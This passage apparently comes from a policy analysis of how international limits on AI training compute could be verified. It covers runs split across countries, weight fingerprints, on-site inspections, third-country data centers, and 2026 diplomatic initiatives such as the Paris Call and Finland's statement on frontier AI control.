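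When compute is spread across countries, a developer can exceed a limit on training compute without any one country's workload records showing it. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations per training run. A developer performs 6 × 10^25 in Norway, carries the half-trained weights to Canada on encrypted drives, and performs another 6 × 10^25 there. Each site stays below the limit, but the whole run is 20 percent above it. Norwegian and Canadian inspectors would miss the violation unless they compared their records closely enough to see that the second run began with the weights from the first.

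The same trick would work with two sites in Texas and Ohio, but one government could demand both sites' records. Abroad, the company that owns the building, the company that rents the chips and the developer may answer to three governments, and the host country's data laws may forbid the operator to send records out of the country. An agreement could deal with this by requiring every site to submit a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of each run. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights that does not reveal them, so the verifier could match the Norwegian run with the Canadian one without seeing the model. A dishonest developer could change the code by altering the weights slightly, so the verifier would still need to repeat part of the training.

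Inspectors can combine these methods by entering a site, sampling the chips and checking the workload records there. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation. The host must agree to such visits in advance. The United States has experience checking exported chips abroad, but its inspectors look mainly at where the chips are and who uses them. Verifying a training run would require more time, more technical skill and access to more secrets.

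### Whether third-country sites would be easier to verify

Moving compute abroad might make agreements easier to verify. The United States and China would be equally reluctant to let each other's inspectors into data centers at home, whether in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Neither government controls a site in a third country, so both might agree to inspections there. The host would also have reason to cooperate, because it depends on foreign chips and could lose its supply if it cheated.

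This argument is somewhat persuasive for a site that the rivals design together. They could agree on the building, the staff, the cameras and the rules for inspectors before any chips arrived. The host could cut off the power if either side broke the rules. If both rivals agreed to do all very large training runs at such sites, their inspectors would no longer have to examine every large run in the rivals' own countries in detail. Only one of the eight proposals includes gathering chips in monitored facilities, and it does not require them to be in a third country.

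The sites that companies are building abroad are not necessarily neutral, even when they are outside both the United States and China. China would have little reason to consider Stargate UAE neutral, since American companies are to operate it. Some American officials, meanwhile, have worried about the UAE's ties to China.

Inspections under export licenses do not solve this. If Washington makes a Saudi company admit American inspectors, the United States learns more about the site, but China does not. A verifier of an international agreement would need a separate right of entry, and the developer would worry as much in Riyadh as in Texas that Chinese inspectors might steal its model weights.

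The larger difficulty is that most compute is in the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is outside them, so even perfect verification in third countries would miss the rest. The two governments would still have to convince each other that they were not breaking the limit at home, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten do not try to solve. Once they had agreed to admit inspectors at home, admitting them to American-run sites in Finland or the UAE would probably be a smaller step.

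Third countries could still be useful for practicing verification. The United States and a willing host could test location checks, workload records and surprise visits at one foreign site, where a license or contract already gives the operator a reason to accept them. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue for using export controls to try out methods that a later agreement might need. A successful trial would show that the equipment works, but China might still not trust it.

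### Where the diplomacy stands

On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN's own news service reported a more modest request, that countries "begin discussions" on a framework. According to its report, carried by allAfrica (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models.

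The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He seems to mean testing what models can do, which differs from counting chips or inspecting training runs. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. If governments create them, a verifier will have to deal with more host states, although the pools would probably be small.

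The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, is more detailed. The version that the Dutch government published the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists these signers:

- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia.

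The list of signatories has changed since the first day, when the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI. By November 23, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by November 10 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

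Developers that signed the declaration promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training. The Dutch and French texts list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text omits the word. The declaration sets no limit on training and does not mention tracking chips or inspecting data centers.

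An earlier statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), addresses verification more directly. Published in September, it asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories include several likely hosts of American data centers, among them Finland, Canada, Norway, Singapore and the UAE. The statement does not commit them to admit inspectors, but a verifier could cite it when asking them for access.

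The United States and China were not among the signers. That month, President Trump and a group of technology executives made their own agreement, which focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).
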